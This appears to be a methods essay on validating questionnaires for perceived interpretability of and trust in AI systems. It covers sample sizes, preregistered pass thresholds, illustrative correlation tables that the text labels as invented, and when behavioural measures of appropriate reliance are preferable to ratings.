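The sample has to be large enough for the upper limit of the factor correlation's 95% confidence interval to fall below 0.8, the cutoff for Rönkkö and Cho's "no problem" category. The table gives the approximate number of independent ratings needed for an 80% chance of this, with four items per scale. I assumed normally distributed answers and equal loadings.

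| True correlation | Loadings of 0.7 | Loadings of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 165 | 430 |
| 0.70 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 0.75 | 1,700 | 5,700 |

No sample is large enough if the true correlation is 0.8 or higher. Planning for a true correlation of 0.70 is reasonable, since the corrected correlation between perceived predictability and trust was 0.68 in Schuff and colleagues' data.

Five hundred people per population would be enough to estimate the correlation across people if the loadings are 0.7. Loadings are usually lower within people, because they reflect only how each person's ratings differ from system to system. With four ratings each, 500 people provide 2,000 ratings, or effectively 1,500 after using one per person to estimate that person's average. This is enough to estimate the correlation within people if the loadings are 0.5.

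This sample is also large enough for the other tests. If half of the variation in ratings is within people, the study can estimate the effect of explanation quality or accuracy to within about 0.06 standard deviations. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the invariance test could detect an item on which one population answers about 0.2 points higher than another at the same level of the construct. A smaller shift in one item would change the average of a four-item scale by less than 0.05 points.

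The study would therefore need about 1,000 people, or 1,100 to allow for careless respondents. If each session takes an hour, the retest takes half an hour and participants earn $15 an hour, payments come to about $20,000. A larger budget should pay for more subject areas, because adding people would not make four areas more representative of all AI systems.

### Fixing the cut-offs in advance

Researchers who choose an index after seeing the results can usually find one that their scale passes. Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological measures aren’t toothbrushes*, recommend preregistering the statistical analysis as code, because a description in words leaves room for choices. The thresholds below follow common practice where it exists, but the figures for sorting, second methods and retesting are my own suggestions.

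| Test | Passes if |
|---|---|
| Blind sorting | At least 16 of 20 people in each panel choose the intended pile |
| Model fit | RMSEA below 0.06, SRMR at most 0.08, CFI at least 0.95 |
| Factor correlation | Upper limit below 0.8, both across and within people |
| Second method | Questionnaire and stakes for the same construct correlate at 0.40 or more, and more strongly than any measures of different constructs |
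| Experiment | The interval for the difference between the products excludes zero |
| Invariance | At each level, CFI falls by at most 0.01 and RMSEA rises by at most 0.015 |
| Retest | Correlation of at least 0.70 after four weeks |

An upper limit between 0.8 and 0.9 would be marginal, and the researchers should describe it that way. The fit thresholds are the most debatable, because near-duplicate items can push RMSEA above its threshold even when the two constructs are distinct. If a model fails, the researchers can look for near-duplicate items in a random half of the sample and test the corrected model on the other half.

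### Two invented results

The correlations in both tables are invented. They are corrected for random error and calculated among people who used the same system. The measures pass in the first table.

| Invented data, passing | Understanding, questionnaire | Trust, questionnaire | Understanding, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, questionnaire | 0.45 | | |
| Understanding, stakes | 0.65 | 0.30 | |
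| Trust, stakes | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Both same-construct correlations, 0.65 and 0.60, are higher than all four of the others. We can also estimate how closely the two constructs are related without any effect of shared format. Assume that whatever distorts the questionnaires is unrelated to whatever distorts the stakes. The correlations across methods then give

φ = √(0.25 × 0.30) / √(0.65 × 0.60) = 0.44

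This value is almost the same as the 0.45 correlation between the questionnaires, so the shared format has hardly inflated that correlation. Researchers could then report perceived interpretability and trust as two results for systems and people like those in the study. They still couldn't conclude that understanding causes trust, because two distinct attitudes can both depend on a third, such as general enthusiasm for technology.

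In the second table, the measures fail.

| Invented data, failing | Understanding, questionnaire | Trust, questionnaire | Understanding, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, questionnaire | 0.85 | | |
| Understanding, stakes | 0.30 | 0.30 | |
| Trust, stakes | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The understanding questionnaire is no better than the trust questionnaire at predicting how much people stake on their understanding. The same formula gives φ = 0.94. An experimenter who reported that an explanation raised both scores would be reporting the same result twice.

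People might still have two attitudes that these items fail to separate, and the experiment could help test this. If clear explanations raised stakes on understanding but not on trust, while greater accuracy raised stakes on trust but not on understanding, the items would be at fault and researchers should rewrite them. If all four scores rose in fixed proportions, a single attitude, general liking, would be the simpler explanation.

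The second method can also cause a failure. Suppose the questionnaires correlate at only 0.40, but each correlates at 0.10 with the stakes-based measure of the same construct. The measures fail the criteria, mainly because the questionnaires and the stakes-based measures have so little in common. The interviews would then be a better guide to whether the questionnaires work.

### Advice for users of existing questionnaires

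Most researchers want to evaluate an explanation, not run a validation study. They can avoid the worst mistakes at little cost:

- Keep the original wording and answer options, and print both. The appendix to *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) describes 5-point items "ranging from 1 (Strongly Disagree) to 7 (Strongly Agree)", and readers can't compare its scores with other studies until they know which it was.
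- Score trust and distrust separately on the TPA, unless a CFA of your own data supports a single score. With a small sample, the two-factor structure that other researchers have found is the safer choice.
- Leave items about understanding out of the trust score before relating it to ratings of understanding, and report the full score as well.
- Report ω for each scale and the factor correlation with its confidence interval. Rönkkö and Cho note that most papers in two leading journals leave the upper half of their correlation tables empty, and they suggest printing the corrected correlations there.
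- Calculate the correlation within each system or condition, and give the averages and standard deviations so that others can check it.
- Don't write that interpretability causes trust if people rated both at the same time. "People who felt they understood the system better also trusted it more" is accurate. A mediation analysis of the same ratings doesn't justify a stronger claim.

If a sample is too small for a CFA, researchers can still report the correlation between the scale scores, corrected for unreliability, and say that they could not test the factor structure. If nobody has tested the questionnaire on their kind of system, this is more informative than citing an α from another study.

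### Do new questionnaires help?

The proposed study could produce two more questionnaires, and some psychologists think there are already too many. Elson and colleagues compare psychological measures to toothbrushes because nobody wants to use anyone else's. In one database, they found 15 different tests called "job satisfaction scale" and 11 called "self-efficacy scale". *A Fragmented Field* examined about 30 years of records and found thousands of new constructs and measures every year, most of them used very few times. It found no trend towards a standard set.

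Elson and colleagues propose that journals require evidence that a new measure isn't redundant. This evidence should come from a separate sample and an analysis that accounts for measurement error. They also want authors to justify any change to an existing scale. They criticize, for example, dropping "poorly performing" items to raise α, because the items this removes differ from sample to sample.

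Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues (2024), in *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science*, reply that many new measures are justified. A questionnaire may need different wording for a different audience, and researchers with different theories of a construct, as with psychopathy, need different measures of it. Iliescu and colleagues also regard variety as a test, because we should doubt a finding if a minor change to the scale produces a very different result. General mental ability has an unusually large number of tests, and their agreement is a main reason to believe that they measure something real.

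For trust in AI, I think Elson and colleagues have the better case. There are many trust questionnaires, but few researchers give several to the same people, so the variety rarely provides the test that Iliescu and colleagues value. Researchers who propose a new trust scale should have to show that it predicts something the TPA's trust items do not.

Perceived interpretability is a different case because even the ESS lacks a published test of its structure. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a seminar on evaluating XAI, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) note that researchers have paid little attention to scales for self-reported understanding. New scales are justified there, but the near-perfect overlap between Schuff and colleagues' predictability scale and the older SIPA suggests that they can still duplicate existing ones.

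Both sides of the debate support an open repository of questionnaires. Elson and colleagues suggest that language models could search it for items with overlapping meaning. That would be an easy first check before a blind sort, although people may answer similarly worded items differently.

### When ratings are unnecessary

Some decisions don't depend on either attitude. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic tools needs to know which one helps doctors make better decisions, and an auditor needs to understand the model correctly. Stumpf and colleagues count actual understanding and the faithfulness of explanations to the model among the most important measures for auditing, and consider reliance irrelevant there. They also include the auditor's self-reported trust, which seems to me a mistake, because an auditor who discovers that a hiring model penalises women has done the job well and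 should report low trust.

For decision support, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* uses "appropriate reliance" to mean people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Suppose doctors make 40 yes-or-no decisions with each of two tools, and each tool is right 30 times. With the first, they follow all 30 correct recommendations and 9 of the 10 wrong ones, so they decide correctly 31 times. With the second, they follow 27 correct recommendations and 3 wrong ones, so they decide correctly 34 times. The doctors rely more on the first tool and would probably give it higher trust ratings, but they make better decisions with the second.

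The review found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics, and 20 of them also collected subjective ratings. Those ratings may be useful, but they can't replace measures of behaviour. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) likewise argues that trust scores alone cannot establish that someone has good judgement.

Ratings are necessary when people's feeling of understanding itself matters. A bank may want to know whether rejected applicants feel that they understand the decision, because those who don't may never contest it. Stumpf and colleagues also recommend comparing perceived with actual understanding to find people who are overconfident. That comparison requires a valid measure of perceived interpretability, since a rating that reflects liking would make people who merely like a system look overconfident about how it works.
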